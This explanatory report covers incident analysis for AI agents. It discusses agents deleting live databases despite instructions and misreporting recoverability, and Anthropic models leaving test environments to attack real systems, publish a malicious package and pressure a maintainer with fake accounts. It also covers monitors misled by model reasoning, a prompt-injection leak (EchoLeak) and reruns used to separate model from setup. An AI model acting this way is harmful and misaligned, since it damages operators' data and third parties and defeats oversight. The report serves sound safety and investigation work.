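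Eleven days earlier, a user had deleted live data with the same API command. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a post on Railway's support forum, describes how the user tried to fix a conflict between two volumes and deleted the wrong one. The post does not mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that the command deletes volumes permanently and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard.

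| Level | 13 April | 24 April | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A customer tried to fix a conflict between two volumes | An agent tried to fix a login mismatch | Only in general terms |
| Mechanism | The API command deleted a live volume | The API command deleted a live volume | Yes |
| Missing control | No undo period for the API | No undo period for the API | Yes |

This pair is the best evidence on causes in the four cases, because the same failure happened with a different individual. The control also does well on the earlier tests, because Railway already used it in the dashboard and a written exchange with a customer had exposed the gap before the PocketOS incident. However, the evidence covers only two deletions, and antjanlaban may have used an agent without mentioning it. Even with the undo period, an agent can still take a service offline, but the data can be recovered if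 somebody notices within two days.

### Stated causes and later fixes

| | Replit | Kiro | Meta | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Deleted a live database during a freeze | Reportedly deleted and recreated an environment | Posted wrong advice, which an employee followed | Deleted a live storage volume |
| Permissions | Direct access to live data | An engineer's overly broad role | Could post without approval | A token with full account access |
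| Absent or weak safeguard | Separate databases; an enforceable freeze | Restricted access; a second approval | Approval before posting; probably a check on access changes | An undo period for the API; a restricted token |
| Public explanation | Chief executive: it should never have been possible | Amazon: user error, not AI | Spokesperson: the engineer should have checked | Railway: an agent with too powerful a token; Crane: Cursor and Railway |
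| Later fix | Separate databases, easier recovery, planning mode | Mandatory peer review, staff training | None reported | Deletions reversible for 48 hours |

Amazon's explanation and fix differ most clearly, because it blamed a user and then added a control for everyone. Railway's case is more mixed. Abdelwahab wrote at length about how agents misjudge the consequences of their actions, but the company changed its own API. Replit's explanation and fix agree.

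A fix still doesn't prove what caused an incident. Railway could not retrain Claude or make its customers more careful, so it changed what it could. Amazon might have added peer review because that was easier than making its engineers or Kiro more reliable. A fix shows which factor a company was able and willing to change. That is more useful than the label for preventing a repeat, but it doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

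Most of those who assigned causes to these incidents had something to gain from the causes they chose. GeekWire noted that Amazon sells agents to its cloud customers, which makes reports of outages caused by AI particularly unwelcome. Railway wants people to use agents on its platform. Crane had angry customers and had contacted lawyers. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*, the head of Keeper Security, which sells access controls, called the PocketOS deletion an access control failure. Unnamed employees can have motives too. Some who spoke to the Financial Times doubted the value of AI tools, while Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use them every week.

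Third-party accounts don't necessarily establish what caused an incident. The OECD's AI incident monitor uses AI-generated summaries, some of which conflict with press reports. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) describes Kiro's autonomous actions as central and its changes as unauthorised, although the Financial Times reported that engineers had allowed them. OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) attributes the Meta incident to a rogue agent, while ITPro attributed it to human error. A count of causes based on these labels would therefore differ by source.

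Labels can also change inside a company. After outages on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026, a briefing note for engineers described a "trend of incidents" involving AI-assisted changes. Ars Technica (2026), in *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off*, reports that the note listed new uses of AI without fully established safeguards as a contributing factor. Fortune (2026) cites a CNBC report that somebody deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. Amazon publicly said that engineers had made a "user error" and that its systems had let the error do more damage than they should have. This explanation is better than "user error" alone because it names both an error and a weak control.

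The fix is also disputed. *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that, according to the briefing note, junior and mid-level engineers needed a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that they did not need this approval.

### Faults in the model

Many commentators concluded that the models were irrelevant. A law-firm article on Mondaq attributes the PocketOS deletion to four failures, all in permissions, confirmation steps, backups or human approval, and compares the agent to an unsupervised contractor with too much access. But a company would also want to know why its contractor searched unrelated files for a password and deleted something nobody had asked him to delete.

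The case for blaming the agent is even stronger at Replit. An employee who deleted a database after eleven warnings would fail the substitution test, because most competent colleagues would have obeyed. Separating the databases removed one opportunity for harm, but a model that disregards instructions will also do so elsewhere, including where there are no controls. At PocketOS the breach was less explicit. The rule that the agent quoted afterwards banned destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, but few engineers would have concluded that the rule permitted it.

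Controls also protect only the routes that their designers considered. Railway had put confirmations and delays into its dashboard, but the agent used an older route without them. Huang (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that users authorise a task and permissions apply to single operations, but harm comes from the whole sequence, so a person could approve 47 reasonable steps that together lead to a disaster. A model that stops to ask when it is unsure can guard against sequences that nobody foresaw.

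This is a good argument for better models, but it doesn't fully fit the four cases. The PocketOS deletion took a single command, and an undo period would have made it reversible even if nobody had foreseen the steps that led to it. Some controls need little foresight. For example, Replit's agent can no longer write to the live database, whichever command it tries.

An agent can disregard an instruction without the model being at fault. Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, gave an open-source agent called OpenClaw access to her email and told it to take no action until she approved. It began deleting messages and continued when she told it to stop. Huang attributes the initial, unapproved deletions to the agent's memory system, which had dropped her original instruction. In that case, the model was working without the instruction, and the fault was in the setup. Crane reported that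 in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in a mode meant to restrict the agent's actions. Investigators therefore need the exact text that the model received.

The agents' own explanations are poor evidence. The Replit agent attributed its deletion to panic, and headlines described the PocketOS agent's reply as a confession. A model asked why it broke a rule will produce a plausible answer whether that answer describes what led to the command or not. The Replit agent had also been wrong about whether Lemkin could get his data back, which was much easier to check.

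### Why four cases cannot show how common each cause is

All four incidents combine an error with a weak or missing control, partly because of how they became public. An error that a control catches usually goes unreported, and a missing control goes unnoticed until an agent or person makes the error it would have caught. Publicised failures will therefore nearly always involve both, whichever is more worth fixing.

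Incidents involving AI agents also get more publicity. The two Railway customers lost live data through the same command within a fortnight of each other. The customer who did not mention an agent got one reply on a support forum, while the PocketOS deletion made international news. AWS publishes roughly one full post-mortem a year, by The Stack's count, and the Kiro outage became public only because employees talked to a newspaper.

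Four cases would be too few even without these biases. Suppose they were a random sample of agent incidents and all four had a missing control. If only 47% of all incidents had a missing control, a sample of four would still give this result about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The data would therefore be compatible with a true share anywhere from about half to 100%.

The cases also cannot be turned into error rates, because nobody has published how many tasks these agents completed safely or how often engineers with the same access deleted the wrong thing. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Amazon is well placed to know and may be right, but the newspaper's report includes no figures to support the claim.

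## Rerunning an AI agent incident to separate the model from its setup

After an AI model takes a harmful action, such as deleting a live database, an investigator who has saved the text it received can rerun it from just before that action as many times as necessary. This works because the model retains nothing of the incident except the text it is given, whereas an engineer put through the same situation again would remember the first time. The reruns can use the same model, another model, clearer information or an added safeguard. Investigators can therefore apply the substitution test, which is used to judge whether others would have done the same, by counting how often the harmful action recurs.

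Reruns also show how much the outcome depended on chance. A model's output is partly random, so the same model in the same situation may delete a database in one run and ask permission in the next.

### How to run an incident again

To rerun the incident in which an agent deleted the online shop's live orders database, the investigator first chooses a decision point, ideally the last moment when the agent could still have acted safely. If she starts too late, the record already contains steps towards the deletion, and the model may continue them. If she starts too early, many reruns will never reach the choice she wants to study.

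She then restores the context, meaning everything the model had received by that point: its instructions, its earlier actions, the results from its tools and any notes it had saved. The reruns need a sealed environment, such as a copy of the shop's systems with no connection to the real ones. If she can't make a copy, another model can simulate the tools' replies, although these may be less realistic.

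Before the first rerun, she writes down the outcome to count, such as "sends a command that would delete the live database within ten steps". Otherwise she could decide afterwards whether to count deletions, attempts or plans.

The first batch of reruns should change nothing. If 70 of 100 unmodified reruns end in deletion, the action was typical of this model in this situation. If only two do, the shop was unlucky or the restored context lacks something important. Small batches can mislead, since an action that occurs in 5% of runs has a 36% chance of never appearing in 20 reruns. After the unmodified batch, she changes one thing, such as the model or a line of the instructions, and runs the same number again. If she changed both, she could not tell which had made the difference.

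### Anthropic's four incidents

The most detailed public reruns come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Before releasing a model, the company tests its hacking ability with exercises in which it must find hidden information on a simulated network. In 2026 the company discovered that models had left these exercises and entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) and a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026).

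| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Entered another organisation's machine and read one person's personal information | It used up its allowance of text |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Mistook a real company for the fictional target; in the worst run, downloaded user data and deleted records | It lost access |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | Time ran out |
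| Internal research model | Entered a company's system after its assigned target had shut down | It recognised a real company and stopped |

One partner, Irregular, had built all the tests. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but somebody had left the environment connected. Nobody had properly checked the connection beforehand, nobody was monitoring the runs, and the instructions set no limits on where a model could look. Anthropic had also switched off its usual safeguards against hacking, as is normal when measuring a model's full ability. In the Opus 4.6 run, the command for abandoning the task did not work, and the model tried to give up eight times.

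Four models got out through the same gap, which suggests a fault in the setup, just as a red signal that many train drivers pass suggests a fault in the signal. But the four models came from one developer and may share weaknesses.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools, and an alignment failure means the model does not behave as its developers intend. Anthropic argued that the models had been misinformed about the internet and had, perhaps reasonably, mistaken real systems for simulated ones. But it criticised Mythos 5 for how far it went.

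By 31 August the account had changed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. The September assessment calls them biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was more careful when it reported a separate Mythos 5 incident in August, writing that it could not yet be certain when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

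Anthropic added other causes to its original explanation, but it still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed. The reruns address how much the models' behaviour contributed once the seal had failed.

### What happened when the information changed

For Opus 4.7, the researchers restored the incident and added different pieces of information.

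| Information added | Reruns with any action against the real company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A forceful note in the user's message prohibiting access | 0% |

Evidence that the company was real made little difference because the model had already identified it as real. When the researchers interrupted the run with questions, 89% of the model's answers stated that the company was real, but 75% stated that the model had authorisation. When asked who had granted it, the model answered every time that nobody had. A clear statement of what was off limits, which the original instructions lacked, would therefore probably have prevented this attack.

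The published percentages are consistent with 48 reruns per condition. If there were 48, the difference between 69% and 67% has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the company record. The effect of the access notice is too large to be due to chance.

Mythos 5 responded differently to stronger signs that the system was real. When these were present at the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package, it wrote that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the test environment about 45% of the time. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, and even then, in 22% of reruns, it searched for a simulated way to publish the package.

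Reminders about which systems were in scope became less effective within a few turns. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when three of its own turns separated the two. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the internal research model and Opus 4.7. A single line at the start of a run lasting many hours may therefore be a weak control, like a memo to hospital staff.

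The internal research model had been the most encouraging case in July because it stopped by itself, which made Anthropic cautiously optimistic. That outcome was probably luck, since the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns from the same point. Changing the setup had a much larger effect. When the instructions offered a way to end an impossible task without penalty, the model took it in every rerun within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

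### Questioning the model

Investigators can also interrupt a rerun to question the model about its situation. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that real systems might be affected. By the time it published the package, almost none did. Its answers acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when it was told that operators would not read the reply, and 13% of the time otherwise. When asked why it was continuing despite a possible risk, it retracted the acknowledgment in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%.

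These answers are better evidence of inconsistency than of what the model believed. The researchers found that a question's wording influenced the reply, and they relied heavily on other models to classify the results.

Separate copies of Mythos 5 judged each of the incident's tool results in isolation and concluded that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly described its evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. Anthropic attributes the gap to biased reasoning, but the separate copies did not have the earlier context, which included the false statement that there was no internet access. Some of the gap may therefore come from the setup. Reruns that removed only that statement would help separate the two explanations.

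### What happened when the model changed

The researchers also gave other models the context from just before the harmful actions. The table shows how often each model did not proceed on its next turn.

| Model in the rerun | Mythos 5 incident | Research model incident | Opus 4.7 incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original model | 23% | Near 0% | 17% |
| Opus 5 | 100% | Near 0% | Just under 50% |
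| Mythos 5.1 | About 85% | About 75% | About 82% |

Mythos 5 does badly on this form of the substitution test, since most other models held back more than half the time in the same position. But Opus 5 was among the best models in one incident and among the worst in another, so a model's error rate depends on the situation. The comparison may also be biased against the original models, because each was continuing its own reasoning and may be more likely to follow it than another model would be.

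The measured rate also depends on how the outcome is defined. Mythos 5 went ahead in 77% of these reruns, compared with about 45% in the earlier experiment from the same decision point. The earlier experiment covered five turns and counted actions outside the test environment, while this one covered a single turn.

Anthropic also built simulated exercises that began from scratch, so that models wouldn't be given a history they hadn't produced. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The program running the exercise was designed to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, and the gap between the models is more informative than the rates themselves.

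A model's fault can come from a missing control. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible. It released the version without them, partly because employees found it more usable, and now considers that a mistake. In a later experiment, a version with more such training averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Investigators who ask only whether the model or the test environment was at fault would miss Anthropic's decision about which version to release.

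### Two models, with and without a safeguard

To find out whether a safeguard works equally well for every model, an investigator needs to test each model with and without it, because changing one thing at a time does not show this. Suppose the shop reruns its deletion with Model A, which caused the incident, and Model B. The safeguard is a monitoring program that reads each command and the model's reasons for it, and blocks commands that look harmful. The shop runs each combination 100 times, and the table shows how many runs end with the live database deleted.

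| | Without safeguard | With safeguard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 10 | 25 |
| Model B | 20 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Average | 30 | 7.5 | – |

A main effect is the average difference that one factor makes. The safeguard's main effect is 30 − 7.5 = 22.5 percentage points, and the model's is 25 − 12.5 = 12.5 points. Adding the safeguard alone prevents 30 of Model A's 40 failures, switching to Model B alone prevents 20, and making both changes prevents 35.

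The interaction is the difference between the safeguard's effects on the two models. The safeguard prevents 30 failures with Model A and 15 with Model B, so the interaction is 15 points. The safeguard stops 75% of failures with either model, as the failure formula would predict for a control that lets a quarter of errors through. The interaction arises because Model A makes more errors, not because the safeguard works better on Model A.

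If Model B with the safeguard had 18 failures instead of five, the safeguard would stop only 10% of Model B's failures. Model B would then be the safer model without the safeguard but the more dangerous model with it, and the averages would not show this. Something similar can happen with real monitors. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the recorded incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

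With 100 runs per combination, the results are still quite uncertain. For Model A without the safeguard, the standard error is:

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 100) = 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 30% to 50%. The interaction estimate combines the uncertainty of all four results, so its interval runs from about 1 to 29 points. An investigator who cares about the interaction will need several hundred runs per combination.

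Even four hundred reruns of one deletion are evidence only about that deletion. The models might rank differently in another incident, as they did in Anthropic's.

### The same model in another setup

The AISI incident is a useful comparison because Mythos 5 was working in a different organisation's test, with internet access that AISI had deliberately enabled. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious run, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

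Kumari (*Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*) reports that when Anthropic reran the incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began this attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models. A warning worked much better before the attack than during it. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the rate fell from 83% to 13% when researchers edited the model's notes beforehand to warn of harm to real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped in only 2% of reruns, or 5% with explicit evidence that the people were real.

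*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's own simulated versions of the test. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other developers showed similar results. Together with Anthropic's reruns, this is good evidence that the model contributed to both sets of incidents. It does not rule out the setups as a cause, because AISI had also disabled the usual safeguards and has since strengthened its own containment and monitoring.

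### Limits of reruns

A model that suspects a test may behave better because it expects to be watched, or worse because it assumes that nothing it damages is real. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, models took severely harmful actions only when they had described the environment, or the people in it, as fake. They were right, so the result is hard to apply to real systems. Newer models may make test results even harder to apply. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the latest Claude models voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

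The original environment may also no longer exist. Nobody can restore the public internet as it was on the day of an incident, and in longer reruns Anthropic had a Claude model invent the replies from outside systems. The developer may have replaced the version of the model involved. Anthropic did not rerun the Opus 4.6 incident, partly because it involved an early version of an older model.

The developer usually has the best access to the model and the records, so it often ends up investigating itself. Anthropic's September account deserves some credit for being less flattering to its models than the July account, but the company still chose which experiments to run and report.

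An outside review could help. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* says Anthropic engaged METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for an initial eight weeks, with broad access to transcripts and employees. News searches in November 2026 found no published METR review of these incidents. METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says it is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents.

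Two other METR publications show how terms of access can limit a review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's own report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers had much more access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic has published the transcript of the Mythos 5 package incident, so outsiders can rerun it with other models, but repeating the original experiment requires access to Mythos 5, which Anthropic has restricted to selected organisations.

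## Writing an AI agent incident record that can be compared

Investigators can rerun an incident only if somebody saved the text the model received, and they can compare two incidents only if both records contain the same facts. Public disclosures rarely contain enough for either. Manifold Security, an AI security vendor, keeps a list of publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the list had 59 incidents on 30 October 2026. Only 12% of the disclosures gave the exact model and version, and 24% fully disclosed the root cause. Companies had not fully revealed 92% of the core details Manifold looked for about each agent's setup, such as its settings and its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model).

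The model version was disclosed for about seven of the 59 incidents (12 per cent). Comparing two incidents by model version requires the version for both, so only 21 of the 1,711 possible pairs qualify. Manifold has a commercial interest in showing that information is scarce, and it chose which details to count as core. Its figure for model versions is the easiest to trust, because anybody can check whether a disclosure names one. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that the industry had no explicit standards for what incident reports should contain, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

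### Fields that the tests require

To check whether failures recur with the same individual, investigators need to know who took part. The record of an agent incident should therefore name the exact model version, the person who set the task and the person who granted access. A product name is too vague, because versions of the same model can behave differently, as Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 did in Anthropic's exercises. The record should also contain the instructions as the model received them, because the software around a model can drop part of what the user wrote.

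Comparing incident counts also requires the number of runs in which an incident could have occurred. Mondaq's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds For Organizations Deploying AI Agents* reports that Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six affected runs, or about one in 23,500. This rate is provisional because Anthropic disclosed a further incident in September.

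The record should list each relevant control and state whether it was "absent", "off or bypassed", "failed" or "worked". "Failed" means that the control was operating but did not stop the harm. "Worked" applies to a control that prevented harm in a near miss, or to a backup that limited the damage.

Similar incidents can need different repairs depending on these states. Models reached real systems during tests by both Anthropic and AISI. Anthropic thought its test environment was sealed, so it needed to check whether the seal worked. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so the same check would have found nothing wrong. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* warns that treating such events as the same leads to the wrong remedy.

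To show recurrence, a record has to link to earlier events and name the trigger, mechanism or missing control they share. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, ask whether repeats of the same failure should count as one incident or many. The question matters less when records are linked, because readers can count them either way, but somebody still has to record the repeats. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) reports that OpenAI will prioritise disclosing new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour, and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. That is a sensible way to choose what to publish, but it makes ordinary repeats of a known failure less likely to appear.

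The record should state what the organisation changed and when the change took effect, which may be long after the announcement, as it was at Replit. The organisation should also decide in advance when it will count repeats, because otherwise it may stop counting after a good month.

### The framework of Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers a more detailed way to look for causes, which it sorts into three groups. It draws on methods from aviation and other industries that trace an accident from a worker's action back to the organisation's decisions.

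| Group | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, training methods, the system prompt, and scaffolding (the code that connects a model to its user and tools) | A filter that misses malicious text |
| Contextual factors | The task, tools and information in a particular use | A vague request, or more access than the task needs |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly | Ignoring an error message |

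System and contextual factors produce cognitive errors, which come immediately before the harm. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" for observable flaws in an agent's behaviour, without assuming that it thinks as people do. Their example is a coding assistant adding payments to a website. It might overlook existing code and plan a duplicate, a failure of observation. It might misunderstand subscriptions and write no code for recurring charges, a failure of understanding. It might make a bad decision by building its own form for card details when a safer ready-made one exists, or fail in execution by leaving out error handling.

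These groups do not match the division between individual error and missing controls. A cognitive error is an individual error by the model, but system factors include both bad training, which makes a model err, and a weak filter, which is a control. If 60 of 100 incidents had a system factor, that figure would not show whether to retrain the model or repair the filter. Ezell and colleagues also warn that system and contextual factors can be hard to tell apart. The groups work better as a checklist of possible causes than as categories to count.

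The most useful part of the framework connects each group to the evidence that could test it.

| Evidence | Causes it can help to test |
|---|---|
| System prompt, scaffolding logs, system documentation, records of changes | System factors |
| User's request, outside information such as web pages, details of the tools | Contextual factors |
| Model's written reasoning, its responses and actions, timestamps | All three groups |

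Investigators who lack the model's reasoning and actions can therefore say little about cognitive errors. Ezell and colleagues show this with EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private data. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. The public advisories show that the instructions arrived by email and that Copilot's filters caught neither them nor the leak. They don't show whether Copilot mistook the instructions for the user's own or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. Better labelling of outside text might prevent the mistake, but it would help less if Copilot had recognised the instructions as malicious.

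Much of this evidence is sensitive, so Ezell and colleagues separate what belongs in an incident report from what developers and the companies that deploy agents should keep for investigators.

| | In the report | Retained for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that contain nothing sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of every component, with timestamps and anonymised identifiers |
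| System | Exact version, links to public documentation, non-sensitive settings such as temperature (how random the output is) | Training details and a record of changes to the model and scaffolding |
| Tools | Name, version, what each tool allows, and what access it requires | What the agent attempted, what the tool returned, and how the agent obtained access |

For severe incidents, they also want investigators to have secure access to the scaffolding code and the model itself. The division is mostly sensible, but the report should include how an agent obtained access. In the PocketOS incident, the agent used a token from an unrelated file, and omitting that fact would leave out much of the explanation.

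### Competing definitions of an incident

Two organisations can use the same form and still produce collections that can't be compared if they disagree about which events to record. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to people, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment, and a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, also accepts events that nearly caused harm. If a confirmation prompt stops an agent from deleting the online shop's orders, the database could include the event, but it would not be an incident under the OECD's definition. Collections that exclude such events can't show how many errors are caught by controls.

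On 16 October 2026, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published another pair of definitions in a voluntary document, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The document uses "SI" (super intelligence), which MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains is the Trump administration's term for AI.

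The National Law Review defines an "SI control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These measures may be explicit or implicit, but must be intended to define the task's scope or ensure human oversight. It defines an "SI control near-miss" as an event that fell short of an incident but made one imminent or reasonably foreseeable.

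This definition does not require harm. An agent that escapes from its test environment and damages nothing could cause a control incident without causing an OECD incident. If a user mistypes a name and the agent deletes the live database as a result, the harm would make it an OECD incident, but it would not be a control incident because the agent followed the user's instruction.

According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, "uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the action. This definition also creates a difficulty because it excludes harm from a prompt injection, which is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the agent reads. The agencies excluded this harm because they wanted to identify agents that depart from their task by themselves. If it were counted, a model that attackers often target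 might look less reliable than one they ignore.

But investigators may have to find the cause before they know whether an event belongs in the collection, and a hidden instruction can be hard to find. The exclusion can also hide repeated failures. Suppose the shop's agent has permission to delete live data. In March it deletes the orders database on its own initiative, and in May it does so because of an instruction hidden in a customer's email. Removing the permission would have prevented both losses, but only the March deletion counts as a control incident. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, calls the exclusion a blind spot. A better solution is to record both events and note whether an adversary was involved.

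The agencies also ask organisations to share incidents and near misses voluntarily with NIST and the NSA. They want these reports to focus on the unsanctioned actions, why they happened, and which systems the agent compromised. Organisations should also give affected parties timelines and transcripts, which would help a company like PocketOS complete its own record.

### Existing templates and taxonomies

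Sidhu and colleagues propose a reporting template with several features worth copying. Reporters mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. They describe what the system did separately from the suspected causes, and they give the model's name and version as well as its intended and actual use. A common identifier links the initial report to later ones about the same incident.

The template is less suitable for explaining repeated failures. It has one optional box for "known limitations or safety measures", so a reporter need not say whether a control was absent or switched off. The identifier links reports about one incident, but the form for initial and follow-up reports has no field for earlier incidents, exposure or corrective actions. The end date is the date the system returned to normal, which may be well before anyone removes the cause.

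Their monitoring guidelines would supply some of the missing evidence. They recommend recording inputs, outputs, model versions and settings while a system is in use, and keeping a timestamped, tamper-evident record of changes to safeguards and tool access. An investigator could then establish whether somebody had switched off a control before or after the incident.

According to Sidhu and colleagues, the OECD's common reporting framework has 29 criteria and covers more about how an organisation was using the system, including its autonomy and its interactions with other systems. It also covers whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and has more specific categories such as overreliance, intentional misuse and human error. These prompts are helpful, but "human error" alone does not identify whose error it was, just as Amazon's "user error" did not in the Kiro outage.

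The AI Incident Database classifies incidents using several taxonomies. One classifies a system's goals, methods and technical failures, with each label marked as known or potential. Another, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, classifies harm. MIT's categories include whether a person or an AI caused the event, whether it was intentional, and when it happened. Having several taxonomies can be useful because they record different information, but Sidhu and colleagues note that none covers the whole database.

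A category can also hide a difference that matters for prevention. Ezell and colleagues repeat an example of two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after it braked unexpectedly and the other after it misidentified a stop sign. A broad taxonomy could classify both as collisions with similar injuries and the same technical cause. Reviewers may also disagree about labels, as they do in other incident reviews. They can reclassify an incident later if the record contains the facts, but not if it contains only a label.

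### A complete record form

The following form combines the fields the tests require with the best parts of these proposals.

| | Field | What to enter | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identifier | A permanent number, and whether the report is initial, follow-up or final | Which reports describe the same event |
| 2 | Dates | Start, detection and end | How long the failure went unnoticed |
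| 3 | Outcome | Incident or near miss; who or what suffered harm, and how much | Severity |
| 4 | Sequence | The agent's actions in order, without causes | Trigger and mechanism |
| 5 | Model | Exact version and settings; agent product and its version | Whether failures follow a model |
| 6 | People | Roles of those who set the task, granted access and approved actions | Whether failures follow a person |
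| 7 | Instructions | Everything the model had received before the harmful action | Whether the model departed from its instructions |
| 8 | Adversary | Attack or hidden instruction: yes, no or unknown | Which definitions the event meets |
| 9 | Permissions | What each tool allowed, how the agent obtained access, and whether the task needed it | Excessive access |
| 10 | Controls | For each one: absent, off, bypassed, failed or worked | What was missing |
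| 11 | Earlier warnings | Who had proposed the missing control and when; where else it was in use | Whether the finding depends on hindsight |
| 12 | Earlier events | Their identifiers, and the shared trigger, mechanism or missing control | Recurrence |
| 13 | Exposure | Comparable runs in a stated period, including harmless ones | Failure rate |
| 14 | Reruns | Starting point, outcome counted, and results with and without each change | Contributions of the model and setup |
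| 15 | Evidence | Which logs exist, who holds them and until when | Whether others can check the record |
| 16 | Corrective action | What changed, and when it took effect | What to evaluate |
| 17 | Follow-up | A date set in advance; repeats and exposure since the fix | Whether the fix worked |

The record should give a source for each entry and mark the entry as known, estimated, disputed or unknown. It should use "none found" only when somebody has searched. If an organisation leaves the field for earlier events blank, a reader can't tell whether the failure was new or nobody searched.

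Few organisations will complete 17 fields for every near miss. When a control stops an event automatically, software could record the model version, permissions, control and outcome. People could then complete the full form for a sample of these events. The full form is worth the effort when an incident causes serious harm or resembles an earlier one.

### The form applied to PocketOS

The accounts by Crane, the founder of PocketOS, and by its hosting company Railway provide enough information to fill in much of the form.

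| | Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identifier | No common number in either account | Empty |
| 2 | Dates | 24 April 2026; the deletion took nine seconds | Partly filled |
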